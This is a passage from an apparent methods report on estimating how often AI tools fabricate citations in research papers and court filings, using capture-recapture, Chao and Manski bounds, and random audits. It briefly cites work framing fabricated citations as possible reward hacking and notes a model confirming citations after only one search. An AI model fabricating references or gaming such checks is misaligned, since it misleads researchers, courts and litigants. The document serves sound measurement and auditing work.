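A few journals ask authors to disclose AI use in a cover letter or submission form, which readers don't see. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, examined disclosures to 49 BMJ Group journals in 2024, after disclosure became mandatory. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions. This is much more than He and Bu found in published papers, but far below the 50–76% of researchers who reported using AI in surveys.

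The rate at which authors disclosed AI use to the American Association for Cancer Research is less clear. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found signs of AI in 23% of abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024. The same detector had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts before ChatGPT. *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, which could refer to all authors or only to those whose abstracts were flagged. Disclosure was nearly as common as detected use if the figure covers all authors, but if it covers only those with flagged abstracts, more than three-quarters of them did not disclose.

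Computer scientists disclose AI use more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. But these disclosures mostly mention polishing text and editing code. The 109 researchers they surveyed thought it was rarely necessary to disclose using AI to find literature or format references, the tasks most likely to introduce a fake reference. Such disclosures were also rare in the BMJ study, where only 49 submissions disclosed using AI to search the literature and eight disclosed using it to help manage references.

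A paper can disclose AI use and still hide the use that caused an error. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated reference. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, despite its high rate of AI-use disclosure.

In most journals, dividing failures by the number of papers that disclosed AI use would give absurd results. He and Bu's figures imply that, of 10,000 papers from early 2025, about 1,720 showed signs of AI use and 43 disclosed it. If 50 of the 10,000 contained a fabricated reference, those 50 would equal 2.9% of the papers with signs of AI use, but 116% of the papers that disclosed it.

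### From errors per reference to errors per use

Zhao and colleagues' audit gives the share of references that were fabricated, whether a person or an AI supplied them. Calculating a failure rate for AI would require the number of references that authors got from AI, which nobody knows. So the 0.27% for PubMed Central is compatible with very different AI failure rates.

| Share of published references that AI supplied (hypothetical) | Fabricated share of those references |
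|---|---|
| 1% | 27% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

AI-text detectors can't measure how many authors get references from AI. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025 in one study had at least one passage that a detector classified as AI-written. Dividing the Lancet study's one affected paper in 458 by this share gives a failure rate of about 1.8% of AI-assisted papers. But the detector would miss an author who asks a chatbot for references, and so risks citing a fake paper, but writes every sentence without help. It would also flag an author who chooses references carefully and uses a chatbot only to correct the English, which carries little of that risk. The Lancet study also probably found only a small fraction of the fabrications, so the 1.8% may be far too low.

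Laboratory tests measure errors per use, but before authors have checked anything. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that ten AI systems cited as sources probably never existed, depending on the system. When three models had a tool for checking links, the share of links that didn't work fell below 1%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test covered web addresses rather than academic references. Still, the large effect of one simple tool shows that the error rate per use depends on how people set up the model as well as which model they choose.

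The audits also miss many errors that a careful reader would consider serious. Zhao and colleagues looked only for titles that don't exist, so a real title with the wrong authors or year could pass as correct, as could a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and added, "We are far from being able to even detect them".

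Google Scholar creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues identified a growing number of entries with no real publication behind them. Their last matching step accepts a title that several papers cite, so a fabricated title will count as real once enough authors copy it from one another.

AI may also influence which real papers get cited. In the audit's data, the real references in papers with fabricated ones favoured prolific and highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers did. The fabricated references showed the same pattern, so chatbots probably suggested many of the real ones too. The audit counts all of these real references as correct, even if the author never read the cited paper or it doesn't support the claim.

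## Estimating missed failures from overlapping lists

Every list of AI failures is incomplete, but comparing two lists can show roughly how many failures both missed. They probably missed few if they contain mostly the same cases, and many if they hardly overlap. Capture-recapture uses that overlap to estimate the total number of failures.

### From fish to patient records

Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. Suppose someone nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, they net 80 fish and find marks on 20, a quarter of the catch. The 100 marked fish are therefore probably about a quarter of the lake's population, so the lake has about 400 fish.

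The same reasoning works for lists. Let A and B be the number of cases on each list, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If list A contains the same share of list B as it does of all cases, then m/B = A/N, and so:

N = (A × B) / m

This formula gives no answer when the lists share nothing, and it tends to overestimate when they share only a few cases. Chapman's version corrects for both problems:

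N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the fish, it gives 389 instead of 400.

Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many patients disease registers miss, and to count groups such as homeless people and drug users. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains that surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups, so researchers use overlapping lists instead. The corrections can be large. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* applied the method to a sudden muscle weakness in children in one Italian region. Routine telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases per 100,000 children a year, and hospital records found 2.72. Combining the two sources gave an estimate of 3.84, which implies that telephone surveillance missed about six cases in seven.

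Capture-recapture can also correct comparisons between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data (2022)* examined ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 for the others, a ratio of 1.5. After correction the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7, because the lists had missed a larger share of the deployed patients. A similar correction would help compare lawyers with self-represented litigants, because courts may notice the two groups' errors at different rates.

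### Four assumptions

The formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The table shows how lists of AI errors in court could violate each one.

| Assumption | Possible violation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The population is closed, so both lists draw on the same cases | One list stops in May and the other in October | Too high |
| Researchers match the lists correctly | One case appears under two different names | Too high |
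| The lists are independent | One tracker copies cases from the other | Too low |
| Every case has an equal chance of being on a list | Both trackers find the same kinds of case more easily | Too low |

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, adds the condition that every case on the lists be real. According to *Counting the Uncounted (2026)*, a 1995 review by Hook and Regal found that the assumptions that fail most often are that the lists are independent and that every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

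With only two lists, nobody can test independence from the counts alone. Estimating the three unknowns (the total and each list's chance of including a case) requires all three counts (cases on A only, on B only and on both), so no data remain to test independence. Researchers often use only two lists anyway. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed nine capture-recapture studies, and eight of them compared hospital records with one other source.

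The method also assumes a closed population, but the trackers grow quickly. Researchers would have to choose filings from a fixed period and then wait for late additions to both lists, which could take months in a case like *Leiske v. Kidd*.

### 5,000 failures and 1,300 decisions

In a hypothetical court system, 5,000 filings contain AI fabrications, and 1,300 of them lead to a written decision that mentions the fabrications. Two trackers search these decisions independently. One finds 1,000 and the other finds 600, with 461 appearing on both lists.

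The formula gives 1,000 × 600 / 461, or about 1,300, which is very close to the actual number of decisions. The trackers found 1,139 different decisions between them, so they missed about 160. But the estimate leaves out all 3,700 failures that never led to a decision, because neither tracker could have found them.

The 95% confidence interval does not reflect this problem. It runs from about 1,260 to 1,340, which looks precise, but the true number of failures is almost four times as high. The interval accounts only for chance in which decisions each tracker found. The formula leaves out failures that had no chance of appearing on any list, and adding more trackers of the same kind would not change that.

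Failures that are very unlikely to appear on a list distort the estimate almost as much as failures that cannot appear at all. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 failures come from open AI use and 4,000 from hidden use, and each of two independent trackers finds half of the open failures but only 2% of the hidden ones.

| | Open use | Hidden use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
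| On each list | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| On both lists | 250 | 1.6 on average | about 252 |
| Estimate | 1,000 | 4,000 | about 1,340 |

The formula gives 580 × 580 / 252, or about 1,340, for the combined lists, so it misses nearly three-quarters of the failures. Separate estimates for open and hidden use would be right on average, but the hidden estimate would be almost useless. The two lists would share perhaps one or two hidden failures, or none. Chapman's formula would give about 6,560 with none shared, 3,280 with one and 2,190 with two. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* had the same problem with three lists of HIV patients, and attributed its wide confidence intervals to the small overlap between them. Researchers would also need to know which failures came from hidden use, and court decisions often don't include that information.

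### Links between existing trackers

The people who compile lists of AI errors help one another, which makes their lists more complete but capture-recapture estimates less reliable. Of 50 entries that Charlotin dated 19 to 29 May 2026, 22 credit an outside source, compared with ten of 50 in January. Jesse Schaefer supplied 12, Courtready six, Christian Silva three and the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, one. The six from Courtready are the only Canadian entries among the 50. If Courtready keeps its own list of Canadian cases, all six are presumably on it, and the formula would give a total no larger than Courtready's list, however many cases both had missed.

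*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured". In the lake, this would be like keeping some of the marked fish from the first catch and adding them to the second. The extra marked fish would make the population look smaller than it is.

In the invented court system, suppose tracker A has 1,000 of the 1,300 decisions, and tracker B's own searches would find 400, including 308 that A also has. A then sends B 200 of its entries, 62 of which B would have found anyway. B now has 538 entries and shares 446 with A, so the formula gives about 1,210 instead of 1,300. Leaving out every entry that B credits to A makes the estimate too high. B would then have 338 entries and share 246 with A, which gives about 1,370, because this also removes the 62 decisions that B would have found without A's help. If tips are the only link between the trackers, the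 truth lies between the two results, so Charlotin's habit of crediting his sources would help anyone who tried this.

Some lists are too closely linked to be worth comparing. Liu and colleagues merged their own list of court filings with Charlotin's. If a merged list contains everything on Charlotin's list, the formula returns the size of the merged list, as though no cases were missing. Pfefferkorn's 114 lawyer cases, published by Stanford CIS, also all come from Charlotin's database.

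The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor have separate staff and methods, but Mengesha and colleagues think, without having measured the overlap, that the two probably draw on many of the same news sources. This is plausible because both can easily find a story in a large English-language newspaper and miss one in a small local paper. They may come to share more sources, since the OECD plans to accept submissions from the public and add court rulings. A specialised registry wouldn't necessarily be more independent. One research site supplies the largest block of reports in the Agent Incident Registry, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so any other registry that follows that site will contain many of the same reports.

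The counts can also be too small to give a useful estimate. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD monitor. Chapman's formula would give a total of six if all three were also in the AI Incident Database, eight if two were, 13 if one was, and 27 if none were. One error in matching cases could therefore double the estimate, and even 27 would cover only the kind of case that reaches the news.

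### A docket scan and opponents' objections

A better pair of lists would include failures that no judge has written about. For one list, software could check the citations in every filing from a few courts over a fixed period. The other could include every letter or motion in which an opponent complained about a false citation, whether or not the judge responded.

Suppose the scan finds 4,000 of the 5,000 failures, and opponents object to 1,500, of which 1,200 are also in the scan. The formula gives 4,000 × 1,500 / 1,200 = 5,000. The scan found 80% of the failures that opponents noticed, so it presumably found about 80% of the others. This works even if some filings have no opponent, as long as the scan is equally likely to find every failure.

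The two lists probably aren't independent, because software and opponents are both likely to find an invented case more easily than a misrepresented real one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, nearly all the models found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names, but the weaker ones found only around half of the false quotations and misrepresentations. Suppose that 3,000 of the 5,000 failures are invented cases and 2,000 are misrepresentations. The scan finds 90% of the invented cases and 50% of the misrepresentations, while opponents object to 40% and 10%. The lists then have 3,700 and 1,400 entries, with 1,180 on both, and the estimate is about 4,390 instead of 5,000.

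Researchers can correct this by estimating each type of error separately, which gives the right answer for both. They can do this because the type of error is visible in the filing, unlike hidden use. But some errors within each type would still be easier to notice than others. For example, a misrepresentation in the main argument is easier to notice than one in a footnote.

False alarms would instead push the estimate up. The most precise system that Liu and colleagues tested, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was correct on 76% of the passages it flagged. At that rate, a scan that found 4,000 real failures would also flag about 1,260 correct citations, and the estimate would rise from 5,000 to about 6,570. The problem would probably be worse in real filings, where errors are rarer than in the test, because the researchers had inserted errors into half of their excerpts from appeal briefs. Gemini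 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, the free archive. Newer models should do better, but a person would still have to check every flag before counting it.

The lists could also become linked over time. If opponents start using the same software as the researchers, both will miss the same errors. If the researchers publish their results while cases are still open, opponents will read them and object. Researchers also need a rule for matching entries across the lists. In the Nebraska divorce appeal, a scan would list both the original brief and its replacement, but the wife's side made only one motion.

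### Three or more lists

With three lists, researchers can allow for some links between them, usually by using a log-linear model. This model predicts the logarithm of the number of cases in each combination of lists, using a term for each list and, where needed, terms for links between lists.

Three lists produce seven visible combinations, such as "on A and B but not C". Researchers want to estimate the eighth, the cases on none of the lists. A model with every possible link would need eight quantities, which seven counts can't determine, so researchers have to assume that at least one link is absent. They usually leave out the three-way link, which means assuming that the strength of the link between any two lists doesn't depend on whether a case is on the third. Jones and colleagues quote someone describing this assumption as an "act of faith".

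Records of treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 heroin and crack cocaine users in England in 2009–10. Four models fitted the counts from these records perfectly but gave very different estimates of the total number of users.

| Assumption about people missing from the records | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people with no recorded arrest | 288,000 |
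| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| Any two lists may be linked, but there is no three-way link | 927,000 |

The usual rules would select the last model. Its total is more than three times an earlier published estimate and would mean that 2.7% of people aged 15–64 used these drugs, which experts consider infeasible. With prison records added, the best-fitting of 113 models gave an even less plausible total of 1.6 million.

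One reason the usual assumption fails is that the police and probation services refer people to treatment. Jones and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 with three lists, independent except for referrals from the first two to the third. A model that ignored the referrals estimated 154,400, with a confidence interval of only 153,700 to 155,100. A model that fits the simulated referrals gives about 199,000, but standard practice excludes it because it contains a three-way link without all the two-way ones.

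Adding lists therefore helps most when researchers know how cases pass from one list to another. For AI errors in court, the credits in Charlotin's database provide some of that information.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao developed a method that gives a minimum for the number of unseen cases instead of trying to estimate it exactly. It is useful when some cases are harder to find than others and nobody knows by how much. If t is the number of lists, f₁ the number of cases on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two, then:

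unseen cases ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose ten volunteers search for AI failures independently and with similar success. They find 700, of which 400 appear on only one list, 100 on two and 200 on three or more. The formula gives 0.9 × 400² / (2 × 100), or 720 missed failures, so there are probably at least 1,420 in total. If some failures are easier to find than others, that can only make the true number higher. The minimum also holds if some failures could never appear on any list, but it doesn't show how many of those there are.

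If the volunteers share tips, some cases move from one list to two, which lowers the minimum but usually leaves it valid. False positives and divisions of labour are more serious problems because they can make the minimum too high. If 100 of the 400 cases on only one list were human errors, the correct minimum would be 405 unseen failures instead of 720. If each volunteer covered a different court, their lists would hardly overlap, and the formula could give a minimum of thousands of unseen failures even if they had found nearly all of them.

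### Good-Turing estimates of new failure types

Someone deciding whether a product is ready for release may care less about the number of failures than about whether users will run into a new kind. The Good-Turing method estimates this from the types of failure that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once / failures observed

If testers observe 1,000 failures and 30 types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 3%. Many one-off types suggest that there are others testers haven't seen yet.

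Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the method to software in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* and describe the result as a conservative upper bound. The estimate is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 user reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 43% of the samples. They explain that the method needs records of how often users encountered each defect. In a list with one entry per defect, every defect occurs once, so the estimate is always 100%.

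*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI. A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops when it looks low enough may have stopped when it was low by chance. The paper's method gives an upper limit that remains reliable however often the developer checks it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simple Good-Turing calculation adjusted for repeated checks.

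This method works in testing because someone can examine every output for failures, but it would not reveal what court trackers miss. If five types of error each appeared only once in 1,000 court decisions, the next decision would have about a 0.5% chance of describing a new type, but errors that judges rarely notice could still be common in filings.

### Manski bounds

The economist Charles Manski handles missing data by calculating the lowest and highest values it allows. Suppose researchers choose 1,000 AI-assisted filings but can check only 700, and find fabrications in 14. If none of the other 300 contains a fabrication, the failure rate is 1.4%. If all of them do, it is 31.4%. The data alone can't narrow this range, but a reasonable assumption can. If unchecked filings contain fabrications at most five times as often as checked ones, at most 30 of the 300 do, and the overall failure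 rate is at most 4.4%.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose such bounds for the AI Incident Database to see whether unreported incidents could explain an apparent link between automation and harm, but they don't calculate the bounds.

The same approach shows that unequal recording could reverse a comparison from Charlotin's database. Based on Santa Clara's rates of AI use, self-represented litigants appeared in the database about 3.4 times as often per AI-assisted case as people with lawyers. If the share of failures recorded could be anywhere from 5% to 20% in either group, the true ratio could be as low as 0.85 (20% recorded for self-represented litigants, 5% for people with lawyers) or as high as 13.6 (the opposite case). The conclusion that self-represented litigants fail more often holds only if the share of failures recorded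 for them is less than 3.4 times the share for people with lawyers. That seems likely to me, but nobody has measured it.

### Published uses for AI failures

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI failures go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but treat the counts in incident databases as minimums, without using the overlap to estimate the rest. The closest precedent is in software engineering, where several inspectors independently examine the same program and researchers estimate the total number of faults from the overlap in their findings. Two people could check the same court filings in this way. If one found 20 fabrications, the other found 15, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 25. Their results wouldn't depend on whether the filer had disclosed AI use or an opponent had objected, though both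 might miss the same subtle errors.

A single list can also be enough if researchers can examine the records left off it. *Counting the Uncounted* used software to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. With no second source to compare, the study checked some of the reports the software had not flagged and used the cases found there to help estimate how many the software had missed.

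## A random audit of court filings

A random audit can reveal failures that comparing lists would miss because they had no chance of appearing on any list. The auditors choose filings at random and check every citation, whether or not anyone has complained, so a filing that hides AI use is as likely to be chosen as one that discloses it.

An audit repeated each year could also settle disputes about the trend. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports Charlotin's finding that court cases with invented citations have decreased worldwide this year. Charlotin attributes the decrease to greater awareness and better models. He may be right, but a count of decisions can't confirm it.

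No court, bar association or research group appears to have published a random audit. The closest studies all start from filings in which someone had already found problems. Law360 Canada describes a keyword search of Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026, which found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. In 29 of those decisions, the court did not establish where the fake cases came from. *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, from the legal software vendor Filevine, examined the filings themselves, and Filevine's tool flagged something for a lawyer to review in every one. Because judges had already identified problems in these cases, the result can't show how common errors are or how often the tool would flag a clean filing.

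### Which filings to draw

Federal courts are the easiest to start with, because their electronic system, PACER, holds dockets and filings in one place. *Pro Se Automation* used docket data from 54 federal districts that handle roughly 80% of civil cases not brought by prisoners. State courts are harder to cover, and Hicks notes that CourtListener will soon add dockets and filings from courts in only five states.

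An audit that left out state trial courts would miss the filings that trackers cover least. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) includes only one state trial court opinion among its 11 and explains that such opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Auditors could choose a few counties at random and ask the clerks for copies of filings.

Auditors should sample filings rather than cases, because taking one filing from each case would give too little weight to the busiest cases. Self-represented litigants' cases now generate 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI, according to *Pro Se Automation*. Auditors should also sample only filings that cite at least one case, since a filing without citations, such as a change-of-address notice, can't contain a fabricated one.

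Auditors would then divide the filings into strata by type of filer, level of court and year, and sample each one separately. This lets them take more filings from a small group with many errors. In the invented example below, self-represented litigants file 15% of the documents, and the audit covers 9,500 filings. The margins are in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

| Filer | True failure rate | Filings drawn in proportion | Filings drawn with extra self-represented filers |
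|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented | 4% | 1,425 (±1.0) | 3,100 (±0.7) |
| Lawyer | 0.5% | 8,075 (±0.15) | 6,400 (±0.17) |
| All | 1.03% | 9,500 (±0.20) | 9,500 (±0.18) |

The second design is more precise for self-represented litigants and slightly better overall. But the auditors must weight the two groups by their real shares of filings. If they divided the 156 failures they expect to find by 9,500, they would report 1.6% instead of 1.03%.

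### How many filings

For a simple random draw, the number of filings needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 filings. Halving the margin would require four times as many filings.

Each added stratum leaves fewer filings per group. Two types of filer, three levels of court and four years make 24 groups, with about 400 filings each if the auditors divide 9,500 equally. A rate of 1% in one group would then have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, which is too wide to compare one year with the next.

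If auditors find no fabrications, the true rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of finding none in n filings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A court that checks 100 filings and finds no fabrications can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. If it checks 1,500 and finds none, it can rule out rates above 0.2%.

### Filings from before 2022

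An audit of court filings can find false citations without showing whether AI produced them, so auditors need filings from before generative AI to learn how many false citations people produce unaided. Liu and colleagues found some false citations while building a test from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. They list 17 human errors, three of which gave the wrong volume number for a series of law reports. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at volume 216 instead of 276. They also couldn't find three other citations on Westlaw, but weren't confident that the cases didn't exist.

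The ChatGPT experiment would have counted a mistyped citation as a fabrication, so typos could raise the apparent failure rate. Auditors could record a citation as a probable typo if changing a digit or two leads to the named case. This rule would misclassify a few chatbot errors as typos, but applying it to both old and new filings would keep the comparison fair.

Suppose 1.0% of 9,500 recent filings and 0.2% of 3,000 older ones contain a false citation. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Zhao and colleagues used the same subtraction for scientific references. It has the same weakness here, because the mix of filers has changed since 2021. Calculating the difference separately for self-represented litigants and for lawyers removes part of the problem.

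The 0.8% is still a share of all filings. If AI helped write 18% of them, the failure rate per AI-assisted filing is about 4.4%, and if AI helped write 54%, it is about 1.5%. So an audit largely solves the problem of unrecorded failures but leaves the number of AI-assisted filings uncertain. AI-text detectors can't determine that number reliably because, as Stanford HAI found, their results depend heavily on the settings.

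### Why most automated flags would be false

Software could do much of the checking, but current systems make too many mistakes to work alone. The Princeton team's benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from the old appeal briefs, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided. The researchers tested systems on 390 of the excerpts. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 55.0%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors but raised fewer false alarms, so its F1 score was higher, at 68.8%.

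GPT-5 found every non-existent case and every mismatched name, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The perfect score on non-existent cases may overstate its ability, because the researchers created those citations using law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas a chatbot can invent a case in a real series. The result for mismatched names is more reassuring, because those errors used real citations.

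These scores count passages, not filings. A system gets credit for finding an error if the passage it quotes contains the marked error or lies within it. The benchmark also contains 1,107 errors among 4,499 citations, about one in four. The published figures imply that GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false flags per 100 correct citations, and Claude Code about 6.4. At those rates, if only 1% of citations were wrong, nearly all the flags would be false.

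A newer test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), has the same problem. It gave models a passage of legal text and the source it cited, and asked whether the source supported the point. The models caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 52–83% of the errors in legal briefs and 37–61% in court opinions. The table applies the Princeton and Verma results to 10,000 citations, 100 of them wrong. The Princeton results cover all five types of error, while the Verma results used here cover only wrong page numbers in briefs.

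| System | Errors flagged | Correct citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent (Princeton) | 84 | about 3,960 | 2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (Princeton) | 63 | about 640 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Verma) | 54 | 535 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning (Verma) | 82 | 1,426 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Verma) | 83 | 1,178 | 7% |

A system that caught 85% of errors would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of correct citations for half its flags to be right. The lowest false alarm rate in Verma's tests on briefs was 5.4%. Some of these false alarms may be real mistakes by the original lawyers, because three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the labels for briefs only 84% of the time. Models released since these tests may do better. But an audit that counted every flag as a failure would still greatly exaggerate the failure rate.

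A false flag is even more likely in a whole filing. At Claude Code's rate of 0.064 false flags per citation, about 73% of clean filings with 20 citations would receive at least one if the flags were independent.

### Software first, then people

Auditors can save more money by giving the software a narrower task. If 9,500 filings cite 20 cases each and a person takes two minutes to look up each case, the lookups take about 6,300 hours. Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. In the old appeal briefs, it failed to match about 10% of the citations, most of which used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. At that rate, people would have to look up about 19,000 of the audit's citations on a commercial database, which would take roughly 630 hours.

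The software must check that the name, volume and page all belong to the same case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a language model to judge 31,980 citations, and warns that one search can confirm that a case exists without showing that its citation is right. The model made 48.5% of its judgments about legal citations after a single search, and in 90% of those it judged the citation real.

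People then need to check some of the filings that the screen has cleared. Suppose 95 of the 9,500 filings contain a fabricated citation. The lookups leave 600 filings with at least one citation that nobody has matched, and lawyers who check all 600 find fabrications in 76. The other 8,900 filings look clean, but 19 of them contain a fabrication that the software matched to a real case by mistake. The lawyers draw 900 of the 8,900 at random, check them in full and find two. Each checked filing represents about 9.9 others like it, so:

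estimated failures = 76 + 2 × (8,900 / 900) ≈ 96

The estimated rate is 1.01%, and the lawyers have checked 1,500 filings instead of 9,500. The estimate is less precise as a result, with a margin of error of about ±0.33 percentage points, compared with ±0.20 for checking all 9,500 and ±0.50 for checking 1,500 filings drawn without a screen. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the unflagged filings, since finding no fabrications among the 900 checked would give an estimate of 0.80%, and finding four would give 1.22%. Checking 2,000 unflagged filings would reduce the margin to about ±0.26.

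The checks could be even easier if courts required lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite, as National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes. An auditor could then compare each citation with its copy instead of searching for the case. The auditor would still need to spot-check the copies, because they could be fake too. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responded to a court order by submitting opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

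### Audits of hospitals and taxes

A 2011 study in *Health Affairs* by David Classen and colleagues compared careful checks of records with voluntary reports at three US hospitals. Reviewers searched 795 patient records for clues that treatment had harmed the patient, such as a dose of an antidote, and doctors confirmed the cases. This method found 354 harmful events. An automated screen of billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

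By this measure, staff reported about one harmful event for every 89 that the reviewers found. Courts may record a larger share of AI fabrications, because lawsuits usually have an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. But the hospital result makes it plausible that the share is only a few per cent. It also supports checking unflagged filings, since the automated screen missed about nine in ten of the events.

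Tax authorities use random audits because their ordinary audits target suspicious returns, which contain more errors than average. The US IRS examines a random sample of returns to estimate how much income people fail to report. For 2014–2016, it estimated that about 1% of wages went unreported, compared with about 55% of income with little or no reporting by anyone else. Wages are hard to hide because employers report them to the IRS. Hidden AI use in court filings is more like cash income, because usually nobody but the filer would report it.

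Random tax audits also miss some unreported income. In older estimates, the IRS assumed that for every dollar its examiners found without documents from third parties, they had missed another $2.28, so it multiplied that amount by 3.28.

### Correcting for what auditors miss

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to estimate such corrections in a 1990 article, *Detection Controlled Estimation*. It treats each finding as the result of two separate events:

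share of filings with a detected error = share with an error × chance that the checker detects it

One equation predicts errors from facts about the filing, such as whether the filer had a lawyer. The other predicts detection from facts about the check, such as who did it and how long it took. If auditors assign filings to checkers at random, each checker should receive a similar share of bad filings on average, so large differences in the share they find must come mostly from how well they detect errors.

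For example, suppose three checkers each receive 3,000 filings and find fabrications in 30, 24 and 15 of them. Their combined rate is 0.77%. If the first checker misses nothing, the true rate is 1.0%, and the other two catch 80% and 50% of the fabrications. The gap between 30 and 24 could easily be due to chance, so a real audit would need more filings or more checkers.

The weak point is the assumption about the best checker. If that person misses a fifth of the fabrications, the true rate is 1.25%, and auditors couldn't tell from the three counts alone. Feinstein's method replaces this assumption with others about the mathematical form of the two equations, which are also hard to test. Auditors can measure detection more directly by planting fabrications in copies of old filings and counting how many each checker finds. Someone who finds 45 of 50 has a detection rate of about 90%, if the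 planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Fabrications that cite made-up law reports would probably be too easy.

### What the filings don't show

Some filings are sealed, missing or too expensive to obtain. Filevine narrowed its review to 103 federal cases involving lawyers, but could get the records it needed for only 68. If auditors can't obtain 475 of 9,500 filings, the Manski bounds on the failure rate will be five percentage points apart. The true rate is probably near the lower bound, but the auditors should report how many filings they couldn't get and from which courts.

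An audit of filings also misses errors in other documents. One of the 11 opinions that the Volokh Conspiracy found concerned a message to the opposing side. Fake citations in a demand letter could persuade someone to settle before any lawsuit begins.

An audit also misses errors that people correct before filing, so the audited rate is a poor measure of how often chatbots invent citations in drafts. It can't show whether a drop in the rate came from better models or more careful filers, because the filings rarely name the model.

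An audit could still test whether a rule works. From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, will require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson reports that judges will be able to strike a document, dismiss an appeal or impose a fine for violations. The National Law Review article doubts that certifications change behaviour, since a long-standing federal rule already makes lawyers vouch for their legal claims. Auditors would need about 4,700 briefs from before the rule and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Trackers can't test this well, because the rule could also make judges and opponents check more closely.

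### Anonymous follow-up and immunity

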